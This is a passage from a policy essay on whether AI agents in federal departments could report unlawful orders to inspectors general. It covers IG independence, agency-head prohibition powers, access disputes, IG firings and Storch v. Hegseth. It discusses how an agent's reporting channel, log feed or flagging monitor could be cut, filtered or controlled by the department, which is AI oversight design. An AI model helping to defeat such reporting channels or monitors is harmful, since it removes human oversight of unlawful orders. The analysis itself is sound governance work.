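By this reasoning, the Secretary's plan would probably break the rule. The department's managers and lawyers ordinarily decide whether an intelligence search goes ahead, and an inspector general who made that decision every day would be helping to run the program. A decent counterargument is that checking the legality of a few flagged orders is very different from running an intelligence operation. It is also hard to see who would challenge the plan in court. The railroad could object because it had received a subpoena, but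 the twenty people on the list would not know about the arrangement.

Auditors would see even a power only to block orders as a threat to independence, though it would be easier to defend because the inspector general would never authorize anything. *General Standards*, a chapter from a superseded edition of GAO's auditing rules, treats exercising authority for the audited body, or merely "having authority to do so", as such a threat. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) has replaced the earlier editions, but the reason for the old rule still applies. If the inspector general lets an order through and it turns out to be illegal, the same office has to investigate its own mistake.

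Section 422 restricts agency heads, not Congress, so Congress could pass a law giving inspectors general a veto over AI actions. It has already passed a law expanding their enforcement work. Laguarda describes a 2001 decision in which another appeals court stopped the Transportation Department's inspector general from investigating whether trucking companies followed safety rules. Congress then changed the law to allow such investigations.

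### The argument against enforcement work

Laguarda thinks Congress and the agencies have gone too far with "parallel enforcement", in which an inspector general works alongside the agency against a common target, often a private company or a member of the public. The article gives examples from ten agencies.

The main objection is that an inspector general who shares a project with the agency gains a stake in the project's success. Congress then gets a less reliable account of how well the agency is doing. Joint projects also take time away from oversight. And employees may conclude that the inspector general works for management, which discourages whistleblowers. Laguarda's remedies include a clear definition of "program operating responsibilities" and, more drastically, a ban on investigating wrongdoers outside the agency.

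Inspectors general might reply that they keep auditors and criminal investigators in separate teams, and that pursuing an outside fraudster does not affect how they judge the agency. Laguarda rejects this answer, partly because each inspector general is the only judge of whether the separation works. The railroad case suggests a better reply. Every company in the first round of audits had underpaid its taxes, even though the IRS was already auditing railroads. Taking the inspector general off the work protected his independence, but it did not by itself make anyone else's checks more thorough.

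Neither side gives much reason to keep AI reports away from inspectors general. Laguarda wants the offices to concentrate on overseeing the agency itself, and investigating an official who ordered files on critics is that kind of oversight. The objection is a strong reason against a veto, however. An office that ruled on hundreds of AI requests a week would share responsibility for the department's AI program, and officials could answer later criticism by pointing out that the inspector general had approved everything.

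The railroad case also suggests that if the department's lawyers never look at the orders that its agents flag, the inspector general could audit the lawyers and tell Congress that nobody is reviewing the orders, but should not take over the reviews.

### How long it would take

Suppose the agent in the running example declines and sends its report, and the official gives the list to a model that is more likely to comply. The table shows a fairly quick response from the inspector general.

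| Time since the order | What happens | What the inspector general can do |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | The first agent declines and reports. The official tries another model. | Receive the report and the log |
| About an hour | The twenty files exist. | Usually nothing, because nobody has read the report |
| Up to 9 days | Hotline staff assess whether the complaint is credible. | Copy records and call the Secretary |
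| About 2 weeks | The office opens an investigation. | Send the Secretary a report of a flagrant abuse |
| About 3 weeks | The Secretary's seven days run out. | Brief the committees that receive the letter |
| 17 to 21 months | The investigation ends. | Publish findings, recommend changes and refer any crime |

The nine days are the department's limit of seven duty days plus a weekend. The later dates come from real cases. The Defense Department's inspector general opened its investigation of Major General Aguto 13 days after the last of three anonymous complaints and published its report about 21 months later. The office may have opened that case faster than most because it concerned a senior officer. GAO reported in 2015 that the same office's investigations of reprisals against military whistleblowers had taken an average of 526 days, against a target of 180. That figure is old, and an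 AI report with a complete log might take less work to investigate. But investigators would still have to interview the official, look for a lawful purpose and let the official respond.

Some offices can publish much faster when the facts are plain. On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid payments, according to Devex's *USAID inspector general warned of oversight failures before aid shutdown*. Three weeks later, the aid agency's inspector general, Paul Martin, warned in a short "flash report" that the freeze and staff cuts had left oversight of $8.2 billion in humanitarian money "largely nonoperational", The Durango Herald reported. The administration fired Martin the next day. His report informed the public quickly, but the freeze had been in force for three weeks by then, and the report could not lift it.

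### Five jobs for a recipient

Whether this is good enough depends on the purpose of the report, which might be to stop the act, preserve the evidence, inform others, deter future orders or punish the official. Inspectors general are much better at some of these than at others.

Inspectors general can do little to stop an unlawful order themselves. Their best means of stopping one is their right to direct and prompt access to the agency head. If the official in the running example acted alone, the inspector general could call the Secretary, who could shut the project down that afternoon and have the files deleted once investigators had copies. If the Secretary asked for the files, the call would only alert the Secretary to the investigation.

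Inspectors general are well placed to preserve evidence. They have a legal right to the logs, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a federal crime. But an official with the right access could delete a log long before hotline staff get to the report. Sending logs to the inspector general continuously would solve most of this problem.

Inspectors general are best at informing others, and they have several ways to reach Congress without having to prove a case. Congress can then hold hearings, cut funds or change the law. The twenty people might never find out, because these reporting rules do not require anyone to tell them, and secrecy rules could prevent it.

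Deterrence is harder to judge. *Fraud Watchdogs* (Shuppy and Moller 2025) reports that investigations by inspectors general led to 3,675 criminal prosecutions and 1,015 civil actions in fiscal year 2024. These totals do not show how many defendants were officials who gave unlawful orders, and the successes the paper describes involve illegal technology exports and bribes to doctors. AI reports might deter officials even if punishment is unlikely, because someone who knows that the agent will send every suspicious order to an investigator may not type the order at all. This only works if the official has no other tool that would carry out the order without reporting it.

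Inspectors general cannot punish anyone, but their findings give others grounds to do so. A new administration or Congress might use a finding years after the officials who first received it had ignored it. A slow, thorough investigation can therefore be worthwhile even after the harm is done.

### If the AI waits for an answer

If the agent holds the order instead of declining it, and the department's other models do the same, nobody compiles the files in the first hour. If the hold lasted three weeks, a seven-day letter could reach Congress before the files existed. The inspector general would then have a chance to help prevent the harm, using only existing powers.

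However, a hold is harmful when the agent is wrong. If one of the twenty people really is the subject of a counterintelligence inquiry, three weeks is a serious delay. Delays are worse in combat. An officer who tells an agent to add a building to a target list may need an answer in minutes, and a hotline whose staff take days to read reports cannot provide one. The agent would be right to hold the order if the building is a working hospital, but someone with military and legal knowledge has to be available to confirm that.

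The designers also have to decide what the agent should do if the inspector general doesn't reply. If the agent waits indefinitely, a backlog at an overworked hotline will block lawful orders. If it proceeds after a fixed time, an official who wants the files only has to wait. And if the inspector general's reply is what allows the agent to carry out the order, the office is again approving what the program does.

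A better arrangement would send the held order to a department lawyer outside the official's chain of command and copy it to the inspector general at the same time. The lawyer would decide whether the order goes ahead, by a deadline that suits the task. The inspector general would have the evidence from the start, could warn Congress if the lawyer approved a flagrantly unlawful order, and could later audit how the lawyers had handled such orders. Management would still hold the veto, so this arrangement offers little protection when the lawyer answers to the same Secretary who wanted the files.

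## How much does an inspector general depend on the agency head?

An agency head normally has no right to stop an inspector general's investigation. The main exception covers national security and law enforcement, the areas where an AI report would matter most. Agencies also own the records, buildings and networks that inspectors general use, and since 2025 some agencies have refused access to records without formally stopping an investigation.

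### General supervision

Section 403(a) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code puts each Senate-confirmed inspector general under the "general supervision" of the agency head. The agency head may delegate that supervision only to the official next in rank, and no one else in the agency may supervise the inspector general. Under the same section, neither official may prevent an inspector general from starting, carrying out or completing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena.

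The section does not define "general supervision," and the ban on interference leaves the agency head little power to supervise. The head can suggest an audit, dispute a finding or complain to the President. In the running example, neither the official who sent the list nor the department's general counsel could order the inspector general to drop the case.

Pressure that stops short of an order is harder to classify. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, had a senior counselor examine the work of the agency's inspector general, John Helgerson. Senior operations officers had complained that Helgerson criticized them unfairly in his classified reviews of the CIA's secret prisons, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). A CIA spokesman said the counselor believed firmly in an independent inspector general. People under investigation need some way to complain about unfair treatment,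 but an inspector general who expects a critical report to lead to an inquiry into his own office has a reason to write a milder one.

### The prohibition power

Some agency heads can stop an inspector general's audit or investigation. The Government Accountability Office's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) identifies seven bodies whose heads have this power.

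| Agency | Who decides | Reason required | How Congress learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Secretary | To preserve national security interests | The inspector general reports it within 30 days, and the Secretary gives reasons within 30 more |
| Homeland Security | Secretary | To protect listed information, national security or US interests | The Secretary gives the inspector general reasons within 7 days, and the inspector general tells Congress within 30 more |
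| Justice | Attorney General | To protect listed information or national interests | Similar notice |
| Treasury | Secretary | To protect listed information or national interests | The Secretary gives the inspector general written reasons, and the inspector general tells Congress within 30 days |
| CIA | Director | To protect vital national security interests | The Director gives the intelligence committees reasons within 7 days |
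| Postal Service | Board of Governors | To protect certain information or national interests | Similar notice |
| Federal Reserve Board | Chair | To protect certain information or national interests | Similar notice |

Congress has since given the Director of National Intelligence a similar power over the intelligence community's inspector general, under a separate statute. The Secretary of Energy has had a narrower power since 2016. Under section 421 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary can deny the department's inspector general access to protected nuclear information and to intelligence, but cannot end the investigation.

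The power applies only to investigations that need certain kinds of information, but those kinds are broad. At Justice they include ongoing civil or criminal investigations, undercover operations, confidential sources and intelligence (U.S. Code, section 413). Homeland Security's list adds counterterrorism and matters that affect people under Secret Service protection. An AI agent that searches intelligence databases, picks suspects or helps plan a raid would often work with this sort of material. The heads of the Education and Agriculture departments, which don't run intelligence or military operations, have no such power. An unlawful order there could still do serious harm, for example by cutting off people's benefits.

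Tax is an exception, because the Treasury Secretary cannot use the power against the separate inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (U.S. Code, section 412). O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan give the example of an official telling an AI tax agent to pick political opponents for audit. The agent's report could go to this inspector general, whom the Secretary has no legal power to stop.

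In the running example, the Defense Secretary could block an investigation because it would need access to intelligence. Section 408 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary forbid the inspector general to start an investigation that the inspector general has already decided to open. The ban is allowed if "the Secretary determines" that it is necessary for national security, so the person who may have wanted the files would also judge whether the investigation was too dangerous. The congressional committees might wait 60 days for the Secretary's reasons.

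Still, the Secretary would have to give those reasons in writing, and it would be awkward to explain halting an inquiry into files on journalists. Homeland Security's version also requires the inspector general to tell Congress whether he or she agrees with the decision, and provides that the Secretary's use of the power should not limit Congress's own right to information (U.S. Code, section 417).

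Agency heads have rarely used the power. GAO contacted the inspector general's office at each of the seven agencies in 2009 and learned of one case. In January 1998, Attorney General Janet Reno delayed a report on how the Justice Department had handled allegations about the CIA, the Nicaraguan Contra rebels and crack cocaine. The report contained information about an ongoing drug investigation. The inspector general notified Congress the same day. Reno lifted the hold in July, after the drug investigation had ended, and the inspector general published the report without changes.

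That case is a good argument for the power because the secret was real, Congress knew about the delay, and the delay ended when the reason for it did. The power would be much less reassuring if a Secretary used it to shield their own conduct from scrutiny, and the statutes don't require anyone else to decide when the Secretary has a conflict of interest.

### Refusals without a formal ban

By early 2026, the general counsel of the Department of Homeland Security had reminded the department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, of the power more than once, including in at least one email, according to a letter to Secretary Kristi Noem from a Democratic senator who had met with Cuffari (Duckworth, 2026). The general counsel had also asked for a list of every open audit, inspection and investigation, including criminal cases.

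Duckworth took the reminders as a threat. The letter suggests that they may explain why Cuffari's office was slow to investigate after Border Patrol agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a US citizen. This is an inference from the timing, and Duckworth accepts that the email avoided an explicit threat. Cuffari also faced opposing pressure from more than 40 Democratic lawmakers, who had just asked him to speed up his reviews of immigration enforcement, according to a news report posted by Sen. Duckworth's office (2026).

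The request for a list may have had an innocent purpose. A Secretary can't judge whether an investigation endangers a secret operation without knowing that the investigation exists. But the Secretary's staff would also learn from a complete list whether any of them were under investigation.

On March 2, 2026, Cuffari wrote to three congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, attached Cuffari's letter to one of his own. Cuffari's letter lists eleven refusals. *Undoing Accountability* (Pasternak, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts eight that involved databases.

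Some of the refusals ended long-standing arrangements. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had given the office access to its main enforcement database for about a decade, then revoked it in November 2025. Two months earlier, the department had withdrawn criminal investigators' standing access to a database of employees and contractors cleared for secret material. That access had let investigators look up a suspect without telling anyone. Now they would have to ask each time, and the request might reveal who the suspect was.

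In other cases, agencies refused direct access to a database and offered extracts instead. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) supplied extracts from the system that screens airline passengers, but auditors could not confirm that the data were valid.

Cuffari thought the worst refusal was in a criminal investigation with national security implications, which his office had joined at another agency's request. In April 2025 his investigators asked to use a counterintelligence database. In July the department promised access if the Director of National Intelligence authorized it. Cuffari's office obtained that authorization in September, but the department's intelligence office still refused access. The department also proposed conditions that, according to Cuffari, would have revealed details of the case to people who might have links to its subjects.

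The same intelligence office refused to give Cuffari a routine security briefing he needed to see another agency's secret program, even though that agency had approved his access. He wanted the information for a review of how the Secret Service had handled threat intelligence before the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. That review is hard to see as an attack on the administration, and Trump had appointed Cuffari in his first term.

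The department disputed most of this. Its general counsel, James Percival, replied that the office should justify its requests under a framework of "six distinct variables". By Cuffari's account, Percival also accused the office of wanting unlimited real-time access to every system and of going on fishing expeditions. Noem denied blocking any investigation and said Cuffari could see anything once he provided details.

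A department has decent reasons to limit access to live databases, which hold information about informants and victims, and every additional account is a security risk. But Cuffari wrote that Percival had cited no law expressly limiting his right of access, and that no Homeland Security Secretary had ever sent him a written notice invoking the prohibition power.

If Noem believed an investigation was dangerous, she could have stopped it formally, and Congress would have received her reasons. The department instead refused access informally, which delayed the work without triggering that notice to Congress. Congress learned of the counterintelligence refusal from Cuffari's letter, eleven months after his first request.

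Welch and Blumenthal (2026), two more Democratic senators, asked Cuffari whether the obstruction had affected any inquiry into no-bid advertising contracts that Noem herself had approved. Noem had left office by the date of their letter, March 25. An agency head who may be the subject of an investigation has an obvious reason to delay releasing records, and the right of access still leaves that decision with her.

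Classification can restrict who sees a finding after the inspector general's office has made it. The Department of Homeland Security raised a key finding from undercover tests of TSA security to Top Secret and allowed only 13 people to see it, including three members of Congress and two employees of the inspector general, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Anyone else needed the Secretary's written permission. A weakness in airport security is a legitimate secret, but a Secretary could also restrict a finding that was merely embarrassing, including one about an AI system on a classified network.

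In May 2025 the Education Department's acting inspector general, René Rocque, told House committees about six weeks of "unreasonable denials and repeated delays" during a review of the department's staff cuts. The administration replaced her less than two weeks later. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, a 2026 NOTUS investigation, says that the office's final report has a section on what it could not examine, and that the department would not supply an organization chart for a later review. It also found that Homeland Security had delayed or denied more than 20 requests in six months of 2025, sometimes citing "management preference".

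Refusals to give inspectors general material that is not secret, such as an organization chart, suggest that the departments were not only protecting sensitive information, although reporters heard about the disputes mainly from the inspectors general.

### Money and staff

An inspector general submits a budget request to the agency head, who proposes a figure to the President. The President then proposes one to Congress. Both the agency head and the President may propose less than the inspector general requested. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) explains that the main safeguard is a requirement that the President's budget also show the inspector general's original request. If the President's figure would "substantially inhibit" the office's work, the inspector general can attach comments saying so.

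Senate-confirmed inspectors general have separate accounts that the agency can't easily take money from once Congress has funded them. Inspectors general appointed by agency heads usually get their money from the agency's own appropriation. The Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general is one of these, so an AI report about that agency would be safer with the Defense Department's inspector general.

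Inspectors general choose their own staff, subject to civil service rules. The Defense Department's inspector general also has a general counsel whose only client is the inspector general. A separate counsel matters for AI reports because each one raises a legal question, and the department's own lawyers may already have approved the order.

Funding decisions made outside the agency can also affect an inspector general's office. Starting October 1, 2025, the White House budget office withheld funds from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), and the budget office's spokesman defended the decision by calling inspectors general corrupt and partisan. CIGIE hosts websites for a number of smaller inspectors general, so those sites went down along with its own, including the pages where people file hotline complaints. Those offices lost the complaint link that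 5 U.S.C. § 420 requires on every inspector general's homepage.

The sites later returned, and in August 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the council's shared website as working. By law, a senior official of the same budget office is the council's executive chair, and a bill in the House would abolish the council and give some of the council's work to the budget office. The Defense Department's inspector general was less exposed to this cut because its site is on the department's own network, but it depends more heavily on the department.

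### Who writes the complaint rules

The Defense Secretary's 2025 memo on complaints is a different sort of influence. Its deadline for credibility assessments and its tracking of repeat complainants changed the conditions under which an investigation could begin, though the memo did not stop any investigation.

Hegseth's reasons deserve some weight. Besides citing stalled careers, he said in the speech announcing the changes that people had "weaponized" the inspector general process and that commanders were afraid to enforce standards. A deadline for the first assessment might also help complainants. Still, Newhouse (2025), in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*, reported that lawmakers from both parties expected the administration's moves to discourage whistleblowers. When Hegseth issued the memo, the department's inspector general was investigating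 Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss air strikes in Yemen.

Whether a Secretary may impose such rules on the department's inspector general depends on how far general supervision extends. A deadline for paperwork looks like ordinary supervision. A rule that required the office to discard complaints it wanted to pursue would come close to preventing an investigation, which section 403(a) forbids. Many possible rules fall between these two. The inspectors general of the Army, Navy and Air Force work inside the military chain of command and have much less legal protection, so the Secretary's rules constrain them more.

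The department could therefore change the rules for AI reports after the channel opened. A Secretary who disliked the reports could require a human signature or a minimum standard of proof for each one and describe the change as quality control, which would sometimes be accurate.

### Inspectors general who want to work with leadership

Dependence on the agency head matters less if the inspector general is determined to resist it, but some recent appointees see close cooperation with the head as part of the job.

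Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to Doug Collins, the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, before she became the department's inspector general. NOTUS reported that she ended the office's preliminary public alerts about urgent problems after Collins's staff complained that the alerts distracted senior officials. She also cut sections on the loss of primary care doctors from a report, and no longer offered congressional committees briefings a week before reports came out. Employees said she asked whether they could take some concerns to the department's leaders without writing them up publicly.

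Mason says the office is still independent. She told NOTUS that she passes Collins's concerns to her staff but makes the final decisions herself, and that her work is "not about 'gotcha'". She called the alerts burdensome and ineffective, and said the material on doctors was outside the report's scope. She pointed out that she works for the President and is part of the department.

Brian Harrison, a career government employee and the acting inspector general at Housing and Urban Development, made a more general argument at a meeting with the department's staff. He said Congress meant inspectors general to be "the strong right arm of the secretary", and that independence "is intended to lessen friction, not increase friction".

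A close relationship between an inspector general and the agency head has more merit than critics allow. The Senate committee behind the Inspector General Act of 1978 wrote that an inspector general could be the "strong right arm" of an agency head who was committed to rooting out fraud, while keeping the independence needed to report to Congress. Section 408 also names the Defense Department's inspector general as the Secretary's principal adviser on fraud, waste and abuse. An agency head who trusts the inspector general may fix a problem before anyone writes a report about it. Supporters of presidential control can also argue that officials waste public money when they treat each other as enemies.

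But the Senate committee attached two conditions that Harrison's version leaves out. The agency head had to want to find the wrongdoing, and the inspector general had to be independent enough to tell Congress about it. Mark Greenblatt, a former Interior Department inspector general whom President Trump fired, compares inspectors general to umpires and says the administration has made them part of its team.

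In the running example, a cooperative inspector general would work well if the official had acted alone, since the Secretary might act faster for a trusted adviser. If the Secretary had asked for the files, that cooperation would be harmful, because the inspector general might raise the matter privately, accept an assurance and write nothing down. Mason's decision to end early alerts is also a bad sign for AI reports, because a problem with an AI agent may need action before a full report is finished.

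### Who controls the connection

The agent in the running example can report only through the channel that the Defense Department builds for it, whereas a human whistleblower can call the hotline from home or walk into a senator's office.

The department would also decide what counts as reportable, where the log is stored and how long it is kept. The inspector general would depend partly on the department even to receive the reports, because section 406(d) of title 5 of the U.S. Code makes the agency head responsible for providing the inspector general's office space, equipment and "communications facilities and services".

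The disputes at Homeland Security suggest how a log feed could fail. The department could revoke it, as it revoked database access that investigators had relied on for years. It could replace the feed with extracts that left out the exchange about the twenty critics, and the inspector general could not check whether they were complete. It could insist on separate requests for each official's records, which would warn the official. Or it could leave the feed running but decline to brief the inspector general's staff into the secret program that the agent works on, so nobody in the office could lawfully read what arrived.

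Percival's complaint about continuous, real-time access would also be stronger against a log feed. Cuffari said he had never asked for such access, but a log feed is continuous by design. It would create a second copy of what thousands of officials ask an AI, which would be a prime target for foreign intelligence services. Officials might also stop asking the agent honest legal questions if they thought an investigator would read them. A feed limited to exchanges flagged by a monitor would reduce both problems, but the department would then determine what the inspector general sees by choosing the monitor.

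Many failures would be accidents. An engineer might update the agent and break the reporting function without noticing, or a new firewall rule might block the messages. To the inspector general, a broken connection looks the same as a month without unlawful orders. The right of access to records doesn't solve this, because an inspector general has to know that a record exists before asking for it.

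## Can a President remove an inspector general who acts on a report?

The President can remove a Senate-confirmed inspector general at any time, and the law does not forbid doing so because of an unwelcome investigation. The President must, however, notify Congress of the removal and the reasons for it 30 days in advance. President Trump fired inspectors general without this notice in January 2025. A federal judge found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Removing an inspector general does not close the office's cases, so work on an AI's report could continue after the official who received it is gone.

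### The rules before 2020

The Inspector General Act of 1978 let the President remove an inspector general for any reason and required only that he tell both houses of Congress the reason. Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general he inherited when he took office in 1981, though he later rehired some.

In 2007 the House passed a bill that would have let a President remove an inspector general only for listed causes, such as neglect of duty. The George W. Bush administration objected on constitutional grounds, and in 2008 Congress enacted only the removal notice requirement. Inspectors general whom the President appoints have never had this "for-cause" protection. (The Postal Service's inspector general has it, but the Service's governors appoint that official.) In smaller agencies, the agency head can normally remove the inspector general and must send Congress the same notice.

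Barack Obama's removal of Gerald Walpin in 2009 showed how little a President had to say in the notice. Walpin was the inspector general of the agency that runs AmeriCorps, and he had investigated a mayor who supported Obama. The notice said only that the President no longer had "the fullest confidence" in him. After senators complained, the White House added that Walpin had seemed confused at a board meeting. Walpin spent the 30-day notice period on paid leave, and a federal appeals court rejected his lawsuit in 2011.

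### The removals of spring 2020

Over six weeks in 2020, President Trump removed two inspectors general and moved to replace three acting ones. An acting inspector general who loses the role usually returns to being the office's deputy, so those three stayed employed.

| Date | Official | What Trump did | Stated reason | What critics alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3 | Michael Atkinson, intelligence community | Removed him from office | Lack of "the fullest confidence" | Punishment for his handling of the Ukraine complaint |
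| April 6 | Glenn Fine, Defense (acting) | Displaced him as acting head | None specific | An attempt to keep him from leading oversight of pandemic spending |
| May 1 | Christi Grimm, Health and Human Services (acting) | Nominated someone else to the post | None specific | Punishment for a report on hospital shortages |
| May 15 | Steve Linick, State | Removed him from office | Lack of "the fullest confidence" | Protection for Secretary Mike Pompeo, whom he was investigating |
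| May 15 | Mitch Behm, Transportation (acting) | Displaced him as acting head | None specific | Protection for Secretary Elaine Chao, whose dealings with Kentucky his office was reviewing |

Atkinson's removal is the closest precedent. He had received a complaint from an intelligence employee about the President's own conduct, found it credible and told Congress that it existed. Trump's letter to Congress gave no details, but he did little to hide the connection to the complaint. The next day he told reporters that Atkinson had done a "terrible job" and had taken a fake report to Congress. Trump also put Atkinson on leave at once, so Atkinson could not work during the 30-day notice period.

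Linick's case is more disputed. His office was examining whether Pompeo had used staff for personal errands and how the department had justified an emergency arms sale to Saudi Arabia. Pompeo said he had recommended the removal because Linick was performing badly, and aides accused Linick's office of leaking. An agency head may have a fair complaint about an inspector general who is also investigating him, and the brief notice to Congress gave outsiders no way to verify why Linick was removed.

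A president could replace an acting official even more easily, because the notice rule covered only removals and transfers. Fine had just become chair of the committee overseeing pandemic relief money. Only a serving inspector general could hold that post, so he lost it when he lost the acting role. At the State and Transportation departments, Trump chose acting replacements who already held political jobs there. The one at Transportation also kept running an agency that the inspector general's office was supposed to oversee. The Senate never confirmed Trump's choice to replace Grimm, and she continued to run her office.

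### What Congress changed in 2022

A December 2022 law addressed each of these weaknesses. The removal notice must now contain a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", so saying only that the President lacks the "fullest confidence" in an inspector general would presumably no longer be enough.

The President also may not put an inspector general on leave during the 30 days unless the President determines that the person's presence would threaten people, evidence or property, or would "otherwise jeopardize legitimate Government interests". The last ground is broad, and a President who wanted to put an inspector general on leave could probably invoke it.

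The third change limited who can take over when the post falls vacant. The inspector general's "first assistant", normally the deputy, does so by default. The President may choose someone else, but only a serving inspector general or a senior employee of an inspector general's office who had been there for more than 90 days before the vacancy. The President must also give Congress detailed reasons for that choice. The 2020 appointments at State and Transportation would have been illegal under this rule.

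The President could still remove any inspector general. Congress relied on the delay and on publicity, hoping that a President would hesitate to put a bad reason in writing.

### January 24, 2025

Trump did not give Congress the required notice when he removed inspectors general after returning to office. On the evening of Friday, January 24, 2025, the White House personnel office fired more than a dozen of them by two-sentence emails, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Storch v. Hegseth*, the lawsuit that followed. The emails gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Agency heads then cut off the inspectors general's access to their devices, networks and buildings.

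The eight who later sued had led the offices at the Small Business Administration and the departments of Agriculture, Defense, Education, Health and Human Services, Labor, State and Veterans Affairs. Trump also dismissed the inspectors general at Interior, Transportation, Energy, Housing and Urban Development, and the Environmental Protection Agency. Robert Storch of the Defense Department was among those dismissed (Shane, 2025, *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*), so the office that would receive the report in the running example lost its leader that night. Grimm, whom the Senate had confirmed in 2022, was also dismissed. Trump kept the inspectors general at Justice and Homeland Security.

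Published totals for the firings vary. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) gives 17, the usual figure for that night. Counts of 18 or 19 can arise when writers count offices instead of people, since Hannibal Ware of the Small Business Administration was also acting inspector general at Social Security. They can also arise when writers include people Trump removed in the following weeks. The totals are hard to check because the White House did not publish a list with the emails.

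The White House later described the fired inspectors general as "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" who had weaponized the justice system. That description fits poorly, since several were Trump's own first-term appointees, including Mark Greenblatt at Interior and Eric Soskin at Transportation. Trump also told reporters that such firings were common. Reagan's removal of all the sitting inspectors general gives that claim some support, but Reagan acted before the law required advance notice. American Oversight's *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General* describes the organization's investigation into whether anyone in the administration tried to comply with the law.

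### Removals since then

The later removals involved fewer people at a time and were easier to connect to particular work. On February 11, 2025, the administration fired Paul Martin of the US Agency for International Development, the day after he warned about unsupervised aid. In May it replaced René Rocque, the Education Department's acting inspector general, soon after she told Congress that the department was obstructing a review. Government Executive reported that Trump had replaced the acting heads of three offices by September. In November, Reuters reported that the administration had ousted Joe Allen, the acting inspector general at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as he was preparing to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating with his office.

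Trump had fired "nearly 20" inspectors general by June 2026, according to Newhouse (2026) in *Who watches the watchdogs?*. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an article in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, puts the number he "fired or removed" at around 20.

These removals don't all look like punishment for investigations. Trump dismissed 17 people at once in his first week, before most of them could have opened a case about his new administration. That looks more like removing officials he did not trust. Punishment is a more plausible explanation for the later cases, because Martin, Rocque and Allen each lost their posts around the time they criticized or were about to criticize an agency, although timing alone doesn't prove a motive.

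Some inspectors general have also embarrassed senior officials and kept their jobs, and Executive Functions gives three examples. Joseph Cuffari accused the Department of Homeland Security of obstruction and investigated an advertising campaign under Secretary Kristi Noem. Steven Stebbins, a career official who became acting inspector general at Defense after Storch's removal, finished a report that was very critical of Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of Signal. Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman whom Trump had appointed inspector general at Labor, investigated the department's secretary.

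The newsletter suggests that Cuffari may have been safe because the White House wanted Noem out anyway, and that a bipartisan request from the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee protected Stebbins. It has no good explanation for D'Esposito. These cases suggest that an inspector general can investigate a cabinet secretary and keep the job, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when an inspector general investigates something the President personally wants.

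### Who takes over

The rules on acting replacements have worked better than the rule requiring notice of removals. As far as Executive Functions could determine, every time Trump passed over the first assistant, he chose someone who met the 2022 criteria, and he wrote to Congress to explain the choice. In the letters, he denied any legal duty to do so and wrote that they were not "a concession that the Congress can limit my power to remove any officer".

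When the newsletter published its article in 2026, the Senate had confirmed eight of Trump's inspector general nominees, including those for Defense, the CIA and the intelligence community. Most of the other Senate-confirmed posts were vacant, and career officials ran those offices. The newsletter argues that these officials are on balance better for oversight than additional confirmed loyalists would be, although watchdog groups usually complain about vacancies.

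Under the rule, Trump could not repeat what he did in 2020 and put a political appointee in charge of the inspector general's office overseeing that appointee's own department, unless the Senate first confirmed the person for the job. A cynic could say he followed the rule because it barely limited his choices. He could still pick from hundreds of senior employees across the government's inspector general offices, and his own party controlled the Senate that would vote on his nominees.

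In the running example, this meant that a career deputy, rather than one of Hegseth's aides, took charge of the Defense Department's hotline after Storch's removal. A politically appointed inspector general took over only when the Senate confirmed Platte Moring, who had been a political appointee in Trump's first term.

### *Storch v. Hegseth*

Eight of the fired inspectors general sued on February 12, 2025. They claimed that Trump had not given Congress 30 days' notice and had not given case-specific reasons. They asked the court to declare the firings ineffective, stop the agencies from obstructing their work, and award back pay.

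A group of senators filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting the plaintiffs. Florida and Soskin, who had lost his job in the same round of firings, filed briefs supporting the government.

On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, because he had sent Congress neither a notice nor a rationale. She described the failure to give notice as "a statutory violation, not a structural breach". But she did not order the government to reinstate the plaintiffs. A court normally does so only if the person would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, which roughly means harm that money cannot repair. Reyes held that losing the chance to serve for 30 more days did not meet this standard, and that reinstating the plaintiffs would achieve little because Trump could send the notice and remove them again a month later.

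Reyes wrote that the inspectors general "deserved better from their government". At a hearing in March she had said she was uncomfortable with letting the President break the law without consequence, yet her ruling came close to doing that. The 30-day notice period mainly benefits people who were not plaintiffs. During that month, Congress can ask questions, and complainants can find out whether their cases will continue. The eight inspectors general could sue over their own loss, but they could not easily recover for Congress's loss.

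Judge Reyes did not decide whether the notice requirement is constitutional. The government argued that it intrudes on the President's power under Article II of the Constitution. Reyes wrote that earlier decisions limiting removal were "on thin—and rapidly melting—ice", according to Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* (2025). She paused the case until the Supreme Court decided a dispute about the Federal Trade Commission, so her finding of a violation is not a final judgment.

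The case resumed after the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026. On July 20, Reyes told both sides to file requests by August 3 for a conference on summary judgment (a decision without a trial) and to schedule it for the week of August 24. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, last updated on July 22, shows no ruling on back pay. If the plaintiffs win, the court might measure their loss by the 30 days they should have served, which would come to about a month's salary each and do little to deter a President who wanted to remove an inspector general.

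### The argument for presidential control

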